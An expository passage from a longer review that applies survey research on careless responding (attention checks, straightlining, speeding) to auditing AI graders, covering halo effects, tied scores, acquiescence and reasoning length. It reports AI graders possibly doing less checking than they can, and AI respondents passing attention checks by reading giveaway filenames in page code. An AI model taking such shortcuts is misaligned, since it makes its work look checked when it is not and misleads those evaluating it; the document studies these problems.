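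Low effort is fairly common. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, cites Meade and Craig (2012) and suggests that 5% to 15% of survey responses may show a notable lack of effort. Far more responses may show it for part of a survey. Other estimates range from 3% to above 30%, partly because researchers use different detection methods.

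### Attention checks

The simplest attention check is an instructed item, such as "Select 'strongly disagree' for this statement", placed among ordinary statements. Any other answer fails the check. With five options, someone who clicks at random passes one item with probability 1/5 and all three of three items with probability 1/125, so a few items are enough to expose random clicking. *The Conscientious Responders Scale* (Marjanovic, Struthers and colleagues, 2017) reported a scale that distinguished conscientious from random respondents with more than 93% accuracy. But random clicking is an extreme case, and someone who skims may still notice a short, odd instruction and pass.

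The instructional manipulation check requires more reading because the critical cue is buried in a long instruction (Kung et al., 2018). Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced it in *Instructional manipulation checks* as a way to detect satisficing. Their on-screen version looks like a question about sports, but the instructions tell participants to ignore the options and click the title. Anyone who picks a sport or presses "continue" fails.

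In their two main studies, 46% of 213 participants and 35% of 144 failed this check. Only about 7% of more than 1,000 students failed a shorter version, which told them in two sentences to click a small blue circle and ignore the rating scale. The failure rate therefore depends on how much reading the check requires as well as how careful respondents are.

### Identical answers

Researchers often measure straightlining by the longest run of identical answers. They can also use the standard deviation of a person's answers within a set of items,

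*s* = √[Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)² / (*m* − 1)]

where the *x*<sub>i</sub> are the answers, *x̄* is their average and *m* is the number of items. It is zero if all the answers are the same. Here are three imaginary respondents who rated six statements from 1 to 5:

| Answers | Longest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 | 1 | 2.19 |

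The longest run misses the second respondent, who barely used the scale. Both measures miss the third, who clicked back and forth between the ends.

There is no universal cut-off for the longest run of identical answers. NeoAcademic's *Calculating LongString in Excel to Detect Careless Responders* (2016) recommends plotting everyone's longest run and dropping people only if a cluster of very high values stands apart from the rest. It also suggests dividing each run by the number of items in the set, because four identical answers mean more in a set of four than in a set of twenty. The R package *careless* computes both measures. It also computes others that use the whole pattern of answers, such as Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a person's combination of answers is from the average, accounting for how the items vary together.

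### Fast answers

Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question, or six seconds for a 20-word question. They applied this rule to 5,523 members of a Dutch survey panel, who sped on an average of 15 of 54 questions. They defined persistent speeders as people in the top quarter for speeding in both halves of the questionnaire.

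This threshold will flag some people who read the whole question. Zhang and Conrad note that college students typically read for comprehension at about 200 milliseconds per word. Such a student could read the 20-word question in four seconds, answer in another second and a half, and still count as speeding. Earlier research also links quick answers to more stable opinions, and slow answers to mistakes on factual questions. In the Dutch survey, over 40% of people aged 18 to 34 were persistent speeders, compared with under 5% of those aged 65 or over. Some of this gap may reflect differences in reading speed. Zhang and Conrad intended the threshold to find people who were often very fast, not to judge individual answers.

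To see whether speeding reflected low effort, the researchers compared it with straightlining on eight grids, where respondents rate several statements on the same scale. Persistent speeders straightlined on an average of 1.9 grids, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. The link was about as strong in younger people as in older ones, which makes it less likely that the young speeders were merely quick readers. The link was strongest among people with the least education.

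The results for individual grids also show how often identical answers can be honest. One grid asked whether a mother should work full-time, part-time or not at all at four stages of her child's life. Someone who thinks full-time work is fine throughout would give the same answer four times, and 26.9% of people who hadn't sped on that grid did so. Another grid had eight statements about immigrants, some favorable and some hostile. Only 0.9% of people who hadn't sped on it straightlined, compared with 32.4% of those who had. Straightlining is therefore much better evidence of low effort on the immigration grid, although someone with no firm views could honestly choose the midpoint every time.

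### Contradictions and "don't know"

Researchers can also compare answers to opposite statements. In an example from Kay (2025), someone who agrees that they talk a lot should disagree that they rarely talk. Kay also applies this test to whole samples. If answers to opposite statements are uncorrelated across a large group, enough people are answering carelessly to hide the expected negative correlation.

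*Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) checked whether respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, a large US political survey, contradicted themselves by supporting two opposite policies. One pair of policies was always allowing abortion and making it illegal in all circumstances. Another was having more police and having fewer.

This rule misses many careless people. Someone who chooses "support" or "oppose" at random has a one in four chance of supporting both policies in a pair, and so about a 44% chance of being caught by at least one of two pairs (1 − (3/4)²). Someone who gives the same answer throughout each grid, and is equally likely to support or oppose everything in it, has a 75% chance.

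Flagging people who supported both police policies may also catch some who were paying attention. When the researchers asked some of these people whether they had meant to support both, 53% said yes. Some may have misunderstood the proposals or held an unusual view, but careless respondents could also have clicked "yes" without reading the question.

Researchers can compare how often a person answers "don't know" with how often the rest of the sample does. Someone who says it to 18 of 40 questions, when most people say it to three, may be avoiding the work of remembering. Zhang and Conrad point out that "don't know" is satisficing only if the person knows the real answer or could work it out. A high share is therefore much more suspicious on questions about the respondent's own household than on questions about foreign policy. Penalizing "don't know" could also encourage people to guess.

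### How well the detectors agree

People who fail one detector often pass another. Blatte and Schaffner report that in a study by Kennedy and colleagues (2020), 84% of "bogus" respondents passed traditional attention checks. These respondents included people who approved of everything a survey asked about. In the Cooperative Election Study, the survey firm YouGov had already removed the worst speeders and straightliners, people who skipped too many questions and people who wrote nonsense, but 4% to 6% of the remaining respondents, depending on the year, still contradicted themselves on a given pair of questions.

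One reason is that carelessness takes different forms. Meade and Craig distinguish random answers from patterned ones. On the eight-item immigration grid, which has a five-point scale, a person choosing at random would straightline only once in 78,125 attempts. A straightlining detector will almost never find that person, but this doesn't mean the detector or the idea of satisficing is wrong.

Even two versions of the same detector can flag different respondents. Only 35% of the people who contradicted themselves about the police in 2021 and received no prompt about it also contradicted themselves about abortion a few pages later. People who contradicted themselves on both subjects, about 2% of the sample in 2020 and 2022, finished much faster than those who did so on one, and were less likely to return for a follow-up survey. Blatte and Schaffner couldn't tell whether attention comes and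 goes or each pair of questions is a noisy measure of something more stable.

There is some evidence that speeding is partly a stable habit and partly varies within a person. In a Dutch panel, almost two-thirds of the respondents in the top quarter for speeding in the first half of the questionnaire were also in the top quarter in the second. But Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents*, found considerable variation within individuals in nine online surveys, and measured speeding for each page as well as for each person. A single score for a whole questionnaire can miss a careless stretch in the middle.

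Asking people how hard they tried may not help much, because those who aren't reading the questions may answer this one without reading it too. In Oppenheimer and colleagues' first study, participants who failed the attention check rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9, almost the same as the 5.6 reported by those who passed.

### Does dropping careless respondents improve the data?

Oppenheimer and colleagues tried their check in an experiment with a well-known result. Participants imagined being on a hot beach while a companion offered to fetch a soda, and stated the most they would pay for it. The two versions of the question differed only in the few words that said whether the soda came from a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more for the resort soda. The researchers found no significant difference across the whole sample, but participants who passed the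 check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort soda and $2.05 for the store soda. Those who failed offered an average of $2.43 for the resort soda and $3.05 for the store soda, but the variance of their answers was more than seven times as high, so the reversal was probably due to chance.

Dropping the people who failed the check made the expected effect visible, but this doesn't prove that they had been careless. They might not have cared where a soda came from, and the statistical test of whether the effect differed between those who passed and those who failed was inconclusive. In a second study, the researchers therefore put the check first and made anyone who failed repeat it until they passed. Fifty of the 144 participants failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second attempt. After passing, the people who had failed at first offered $3.23 for the resort soda and $2.13 for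 the store soda, much like everyone else.

This is close to the test for unused ability in AI graders, because people who had at first skipped the instructions gave the usual pattern of answers once they had read them. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had let a random half of those who failed the check continue without correction. Without that group, the corrected students can only be compared with different students in the first study. A personality questionnaire showed the same change, however. In the first study, the correlation between positively and negatively worded items was −0.57 for people who passed the check and only −0.28 for those who failed. In the second study, it was −0.62 for those who passed and −0.69 for those who failed at first and were then corrected.

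Dropping careless respondents from a large survey may change very little. Blatte and Schaffner found that it had a trivial effect on overall vote estimates but a large effect among respondents who identified as transgender. This group made up 839 of the 60,000 people in the sample, and 29% of the group had contradicted themselves at least once. Dropping the contradictory respondents increased Biden's lead over Trump in this group from 59 points to 69.

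A few careless respondents can make up much of a small group in survey data. Suppose 1% of 60,000 respondents belong to a group and say so, while another 2% don't belong but answer "yes" or "no" at random. The survey will then count 600 real members and about 600 false ones.

Dropping respondents who fail attention checks can also make a sample less representative. Blatte and Schaffner report that Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found young, Black, male and less educated respondents more likely to fail. Some of these groups are already hard to recruit. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend making people who fail try again where possible, to keep them in the sample.

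But a check at the start may affect later answers, either by making people more careful or by offending them by implying distrust. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate*, placed a check before or after questions whose answers are known to depend on context. The order made no difference to these context effects, and the study had an 82% to 98% chance of detecting a fairly small change (0.3 standard deviations). They contrast this with experiments on reasoning tasks, where an earlier check did change the results. Grading is more like a reasoning task than like an opinion survey, so an early check could raise the effort it was supposed to measure.

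### Attempts to raise effort

In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (2017), Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues ran six experiments with 913 to 3,046 people each. Treatment-group participants who answered faster than 350 milliseconds per word saw a message saying that they seemed to have answered very quickly. It asked them to make sure they had thought enough and offered them a chance to go back. The control group saw no message.

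In the fourth experiment, the seven questions were simple arithmetic and probability problems, so the researchers could also check whether the answers were right. They asked half the participants to promise at the start to read each question carefully and think before answering, and 99% of those asked agreed.

The table compares the main results with two other attempts to raise effort. Oppenheimer and colleagues compared supervised and unsupervised students who had no plans to study psychology. Blatte and Schaffner told some of the people who had supported both more and fewer police that their answers contradicted each other.

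| Attempt to raise effort | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Failed the attention check | 28.7% | 14.0% |
| Message after speeding | Average number of seven questions answered too fast, among people who sped at least once | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Message after speeding | Got at least six of seven problems right | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| Promise to be careful | Average number of seven questions answered too fast, among everyone | 2.4 | 2.0 |
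| Promise and message together | Straightlined later | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| Question about a contradiction | Contradicted themselves again | 35% | 33% |

Across the six experiments, the speeding message reduced the number of overly fast answers by 10% to 24% among people who sped at least once. Showing the message once worked about as well as showing it every time, and very few people abandoned the survey. Slowing down did not make people more accurate overall, although accuracy rose from 16.0% to 22.2% among those with some college education but no bachelor's degree. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for graduates and too hard for people with less education. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the improvement was barely statistically significant and accuracy in the other two groups was about three points lower with the message.

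The promise seems to have helped graduates more than other education groups. Among graduates, 38.8% of those asked to promise got at least six problems right, compared with 26.8% of those who weren't asked. The other groups showed no significant change. The message and the promise reduced straightlining most when used together. About 12% of people who got only one of them straightlined later, hardly fewer than among people who got neither. In the first three experiments, which didn't include the promise, the message had no significant effect on straightlining.

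Warnings have a mixed record too. Blatte and Schaffner cite an experiment by Clifford and Jerit (2015) in which three of four warnings at the start of a survey improved performance on later attention checks. Their own question about contradictions, which they hoped would make people feel watched, had no clear effect on later contradictions or speed. The people who saw it had already passed YouGov's screens, so they may have been harder to influence than the most careless respondents. The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit, since with 546 people in the treatment group and 669 in the control group, the results are compatible with a reduction of about seven percentage points.

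There is much less evidence on pay. Some of Oppenheimer and colleagues' participants received $10 and others course credit, and the two groups failed the check at similar rates. The researchers didn't set out to test pay, and nobody earned more for reading carefully, so we can't infer from this result whether a bonus for accuracy would work.

### Using a detector on a new kind of respondent

A method for detecting low effort relies on assumptions about how respondents work. The speeding threshold is based on human reading speeds, but the time a language model takes depends on its hardware and how much it writes. Seconds per word are therefore very weak evidence of whether it examined a solution. The length of its reasoning might be a better measure, but researchers would first have to show that graders that write less also check less.

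To detect low effort, researchers also need to know what careful work on the same material looks like. If a grader gives ten essays the same mark, it may be straightlining, or the essays may be equally good. Researchers can tell which by including essays that any careful grader would give different marks, much as the immigration grid includes opposing statements.

Oppenheimer and colleagues also advise matching an attention check to the format of the surrounding questions, because people who notice an unusual instruction may still skip ordinary ones. For an AI grader, reading an instruction is also different from checking a claim. A model might obey a buried instruction to award a particular score but never recalculate the faulty step in the divisibility problem. A planted error matches the grader's task better because the grader has to check the work to find it.

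Finally, researchers need to change how hard the respondent tries, check whether the detector responds, and separately measure whether the work improves. The speeding experiments show why both measurements are necessary, since people answered more slowly but were hardly more accurate. Telling a grader to be thorough could likewise make it write longer explanations and vary its scores more without catching more faults. A detector based on length or variety would then indicate more effort even though the checking had not improved.

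## Audits of grading patterns: identical scores, easy agreement and attention checks

Some methods for detecting satisficing in surveys need only the answers, so researchers can apply them to scores that AI graders have already given. Researchers have found trait scores that rise and fall together, many tied scores and some verdicts that models rarely use, though models pass attention checks almost every time. Low effort could explain some of these scoring patterns, but so could the way a model uses a rating scale or the wording of the question.

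### Scores that move together

A grader that scores an essay on several traits can straightline by giving every trait the same mark. The halo effect is a milder version, where the grader's overall impression influences each trait score, so fluent prose also raises the mark for argument.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in 12 AI graders, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Each grader scored five skills in each of 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. A limit of 100 tokens per response prevented the graders from writing out their reasoning before scoring.

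Good writers tend to be good at several things, so their scores on different traits move together even when the grader judges each trait separately. To allow for this, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the skill, and then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose the model predicts 120 for grammar and 160 for argument, and the grader gives 160 and 200. Both scores are 40 points above the prediction. If these differences usually rise and fall together, the grader is showing halo.

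Sunkavalli had 11 of the AI graders score two sets of English essays that trained human raters had already scored on the same traits, and the AI graders showed less halo than the humans. They had appeared to show more in an earlier comparison, where the average correlation between these departures was 0.26 for the AI graders and 0.15 for the humans. But in that comparison the humans had scored different essays, in English, on different traits.

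| Comparison | AI graders | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and traits | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 in the first English set, 0.26 in the second |
| Same essays and traits, first set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures went up although the human scores hadn't changed. A likely reason is that the estimate of each essay's quality now came mostly from the AI graders, which outnumbered the humans 11 to 2. If a human thought an essay was better than the AI graders' scores suggested, all of that human's trait scores would be higher than predicted. This would count as halo even if the human had judged each trait separately. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

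AI graders may also use too little of the scale. On the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this gap is a statistical artifact, because some essays reach the top fifth only through a generous human mark, and a second grader would probably score them lower. To allow for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human's scores and compared the AI graders with the other human. The AI graders clearly bunched their scores in two of the four essay sets, did not bunch them in a third, and spread them more widely than the human did in the fourth.

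### Judging one criterion at a time

If a grader copies one impression onto every trait (a halo effect), asking about each trait separately should help. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper graders on 125 essays, and median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The drop doesn't prove that the graders looked harder at each trait, because their output was partly random. An unusually generous run could raise all five scores in a single request, whereas five requests would vary separately. Evidence of better checking would have to come from more accurate scores.

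In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive AI graders (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judge 5,003 submission-criterion pairs. The graders judged one criterion at a time in some runs and a whole rubric (a list of criteria) at once in others. In September 2026, the researchers repeated the one-at-a-time runs at high reasoning effort.

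The paper mainly compares these graders with two "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning. Each classifier was significantly less accurate than the AI graders in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, whether the graders judged one criterion or a whole rubric. High effort didn't change the main conclusions either. Those conclusions are about how the classifiers compare with the graders, so high effort may still have made the graders somewhat more accurate.

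The graders also repeated the classifiers' mistakes. When the classifier Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the graders' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The graders could reason and Jev couldn't write any reasoning, so perhaps they all relied on the same superficial impression. But Jev and all three graders also gave lower scores on average than the human raters in six of the seven sets with rating scales, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the humans may have followed conventions the rubric didn't state. More checking wouldn't have revealed those conventions to the graders.

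Simple baselines show how well a grader can do without reading the work. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, a rule that predicted the same ratings for every reply matched 60.0% of the human labels, while the three AI graders matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. On LFQA, a collection of long answers to questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68.1% of the time, and no grader's accuracy was significantly different. High accuracy on sets like these is therefore weak evidence that a grader read the work.

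### Tied scores

Developers often generate several answers to a prompt and use a grader to pick the best. Tied scores are a problem here because the choice between tied answers is random. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The grader, GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain it captured:

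recovery = (quality of the grader's choice − average quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − average quality of a random choice)

Suppose the four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74 and the best choice gives 0.90. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the gap between random and best choice, which in this example would mean an average quality of about 0.78. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice among four.

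The usual check would have made this grader look better, since its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that agreement reflected which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

GPT-5 gave identical scores to 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, although only 16.1% of the pairs had identical reference scores. Landesberg attributes the ties to coarse scoring, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. Coarse scoring can't be the whole explanation, because only 5% of pairs would tie if a grader used 20 values equally often and at random. GPT-5 must have been giving similar scores to answers to the same prompt. Some of this similarity is reasonable, since three of the four answers came from the same model and two of those three from the same instructions.

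Landesberg then showed GPT-5 two answers together and asked which was better, still allowing ties. Among 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally but whose reference scores differed, it chose one answer 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it could evidently tell many of these answers apart.

This resembles the test for unused ability, but it can change the grader's evidence as well as its effort, because a second answer can reveal what the first one lacks. GPT-5 may also have detected a difference when it scored the answers separately, but one too small to change a round-number score. In Krosnick's terms, that would be a problem with translating a judgment into a response, which more careful reading wouldn't fix.

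Comparing answers in pairs raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% when there were two answers to choose between. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Recovery also varied by grader, ranging from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a sample of 500 prompts with separate scores.

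Models also use rating scales narrowly when they aren't grading. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models answer a workplace questionnaire in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the employees. Telling the models to avoid this kind of bias did not close the gap with human answers. Bunched scores may therefore be a general tendency of language models rather than a sign that a grader rushed through a particular piece of work.

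### Saying yes, saying no and taking sides

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and Krosnick counts it as a form of satisficing. An acquiescent grader would answer "yes" too often when asked whether a solution is correct.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on classification tasks with legal texts. One version of a question offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. A consistent model that chooses "valid" should also answer "yes" to "Is this clause valid?" and "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The table shows how often each model gave the answer equivalent to the first label, out of 3,394 English questions.

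| Model | Chose the first label | "Yes" to "Is it …?" | "No" to "Do you disagree …?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,476 |

The models weren't saying "yes" to everything. Braun concluded that in English they were biased toward the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement, but the last column doesn't support this. Braun compared the "no" answers in that column with the number of times a model had chosen the *second* label, although "no" there means the first label. All five models said "no" to the "disagree" question less often than they had originally chosen the first label.

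The models chose the second label more often in both rewordings. The two-label question always named the first label first, which may have made the models choose that label too often. In German and Polish, the wording also affected the answers, but with no consistent pattern across models.

A grader can also be too ready to say yes, a bias called acquiescence. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists of ten facts. It accepted 10.4% of the facts missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. But 25 of its 85 errors came from five of the 130 checklist lines. A general habit of saying yes would have spread the errors more evenly, so those five lines were probably ambiguous or unusually hard.

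Graders more consistently underuse the verdict that the evidence is mixed. In Xu's test, described earlier, four current models took a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the mixed claims, even though the prompt explained the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples. When the prompt only named the four permitted verdicts, the rates were 59.3% to 64.4%.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

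To find out whether the graders had been unable to see the conflict, Xu gave them the same claims and evidence in a new conversation. He asked only whether there was material evidence on both sides, and the graders had to quote some from each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had originally taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims they had correctly judged to be supported or refuted, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed Xu's validity test for this method because they often missed conflicts they had reported in their original verdicts.

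In most of these cases, then, the grader had the evidence and could recognize the conflict. This is consistent with satisficing, but it isn't clear at which stage the grader stopped. Another of Xu's experiments suggests that graders often go wrong late in the process. When they had to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict, GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of these cases its own list included evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of 33 cases. More searching wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the grader had already found the opposing evidence.

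Some of the one-sided verdicts may also be defensible. A grader can reasonably decide that one piece of evidence outweighs another, and Xu did not complete a planned human review of the dataset's labels.

The survey detector for "don't know" answers flags people who give a noncommittal answer too often, so it would miss these graders, who give one too rarely.

### Attention checks

Language models are very good at passing attention checks. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI respondent built by Westwood (2025) passed 99.8% of standard checks. In the paper's own experiment, three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each attempted a web survey 200 times. The survey included a text check and an image check, and all three models passed both every time they completed it.

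The models passed the image check without seeing any images. They read the filenames and descriptions in the web page's code, which gave away the right answer. When the researchers replaced these with meaningless labels, the models' accuracy fell toward the 50% expected from guessing. An AI grader could pass a badly designed check in the same way, by using a cue unrelated to the work it is supposed to examine.

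Even when attention checks are well designed, a perfect pass rate is weak evidence of how much a language model checks the solutions it grades. Attention checks catch people because skipping a paragraph saves them time, but a model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so skipping an instruction saves it no reading. Following the instruction then takes almost no further work, whereas checking a solution can take a great deal.

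Effort can also vary within one questionnaire, so a good answer to one question can be poor evidence of care on the next. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people on two crowdsourcing platforms and identified those who had probably used AI, mainly from copying and pasting. ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 all answered the survey's comprehension question correctly when the researchers tested them, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suggest that the suspected AI users used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Almost all of them came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform with a history of careless responses, so AI use may not have caused their lower accuracy.

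The suspected AI users weren't unusually fast either. They took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Reordered and reversed questions

Li's labeling experiment, described earlier, is the most direct application of satisficing theory to AI models. The possible labels for a paper were new finding, technical advance and interesting hypothesis. The idea is that a model that engages with the text should give the same label when the options change letters or positions, or when the question is reversed, while a model that relies on a shortcut may not.

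Labels changed most often for interesting hypotheses, the rarest category (62 of the 816 papers). For new findings, papers whose labels changed were also labeled wrongly more often, as expected if changes were a sign of carelessness. But for interesting hypotheses, the papers whose labels changed were often the ones the model got right, with accuracy up to 55 percentage points higher than for the rest. Labels may change on these papers because the model has detected something that counts against the usual label.

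A model could also pass these tests with little effort. New findings made up 79% of the papers, so a model that called every paper a new finding would be right 79% of the time and would never change its answer. Li's tests detect a preference for a letter or a position, but not for the most common label.

Li also devised a reliability score that measures how far a model's probabilities are from an even split between the *k* options:

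*R* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*k p*<sub>i</sub>)

With three options, the score is 0 for an even split, 0.06 for probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and 0.70 for 90%, 5% and 5%. The model that calls everything a new finding with 90% confidence would therefore fall in Li's "high reliability" group. The score measures how confident a model is, and Xu's graders show that a model can be very confident in the wrong verdict.

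These tests still help find conclusions that depend on a prompt's wording. Li used the 70-billion-parameter model's labels to compare how often other researchers cited technical advances and new findings. Technical advances had significantly fewer citations under the original labels, but the difference nearly disappeared under the labels from the reversed question. Part of the problem may be that the reversed question was harder, since it asked what was *not* the paper's main contribution and offered pairs such as "new method or new theory".

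### When a reliability statistic describes the work

Researchers who study questionnaires often calculate how consistently a person's answers to related items go together. Zhu shows why the same statistic can mislead when it comes from an AI grader's verdicts. For a checklist of *K* items, one standard version is

reliability = *K r* / [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]

where *r* is the average correlation between items. It is high when work that meets one item tends to meet the others.

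Zhu built the science answers by inserting or leaving out particular facts, so the correct verdict on every item was known. With ten items and an average correlation of 0.098, the formula gives 0.52. A closely related statistic, KR-20, was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would have scored almost the same as Haiku, so Haiku's low score is not evidence that it graded unreliably.

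KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu could move it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the mix of answers. Clustered errors can also raise it. If Claude Haiku 4.5's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they clustered within questions and answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent. Halo could have the same effect, so a grader that gives every item the same verdict might look more reliable than one that checks each item.

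Repeating the grading doesn't solve this. Most of Sunkavalli's essay graders gave very consistent scores when regrading an essay, but on three of the four English sets, even the best grader's scores were further from a human rater's than a second human's were. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts as well, and reporting false passes and false alarms separately.

Known errors also make identical scores easier to interpret. If a grader gives ten solutions the same mark and the researcher knows that three of them contain serious errors, those errors evidently didn't affect the marks. But the researcher can't tell from the scores whether the grader overlooked the errors or noticed them and deducted nothing. To find out, the researcher needs an experiment in which the same grader marks the same work again with different instructions or cues.

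## Reasoning length: whether a quick verdict means less checking

The simplest thing to vary in such an experiment is how much the grader may write before its verdict. Survey researchers treat very fast answers as a sign of low effort, and for an AI grader the closest equivalent of response time is the number of tokens it generates. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a grader that writes 1,000 tokens does far more computation than one that writes ten. It can also write down intermediate results and use them later.

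A model processes the whole prompt however little it writes, so a one-word verdict shows only that the grader did not write out its reasoning. Whether that matters depends on how much written reasoning the case needs.

### Ten tokens against 8,192

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as graders, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Each grader saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and had to answer "correct" or "incorrect". It had ten tokens in one setting, enough for a one-word verdict, and could reason for up to 8,192 tokens before answering in the other. A program determined the right verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference. Each grader gave 64,824 verdicts per setting, on eight sets of questions. Three models always reason at length and cannot give a verdict in ten tokens, so the comparison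 covers the other 13.

The table shows the accuracy of four of them overall, on GSM-Plus (math word problems), and on WinoGrande (puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to). The first figure in each cell is the accuracy with ten tokens, and the second is with up to 8,192.

| Grader | All eight sets | GSM-Plus | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% / 65.5% | 39.6% / 67.5% | 48.6% / 70.5% |
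| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5% / 86.6% | 97.2% / 94.5% | 64.4% / 85.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% / 87.8% | 97.7% / 91.6% | 71.4% / 94.6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% / 87.2% | 97.0% / 90.3% | 93.9% / 92.7% |

On math, eight of the 13 graders were more accurate when their reasoning was shorter, and the other five all had about 3 billion parameters or fewer. On general reasoning, eight of the 13 were more accurate when their reasoning was longer.

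In the math result, the grader had the reference answer, and the right verdict depended only on the solution's final answer, so comparing the two was all the checking required. The prompt for quick verdicts even told graders to focus on the final answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that careless grading is accurate. A one-word verdict on the divisibility problem would be much more worrying if the grader had no answer key.

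Some of the scores may also have a ceiling that no amount of reasoning could raise. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues, the three graders with the best quick verdicts all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with either reasoning budget. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense the questions require, but the graders already had the right option. The scores may instead be low because the program misread some of the solutions' answers.

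Laddha and colleagues estimate that quick verdicts reduce computation by a factor of nearly 800. This is an upper limit, because they leave out the computation needed to process the prompt and assume that every longer verdict uses all 8,192 tokens.

### Grading without an answer key

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as graders, each with its "thinking" mode on and off. The models chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for graders, and judged every pair in both orders. In the main comparison they had no reference answer. Guessing would score 50%.

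| RewardBench category | Qwen3 0.6B, off / on | Qwen3 4B, off / on | Extra computation for 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% / 83.0% | 95.1% / 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% / 46.6% | 60.1% / 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 47.8% / 48.1% | 84.2% / 87.7% | 1.5 times |
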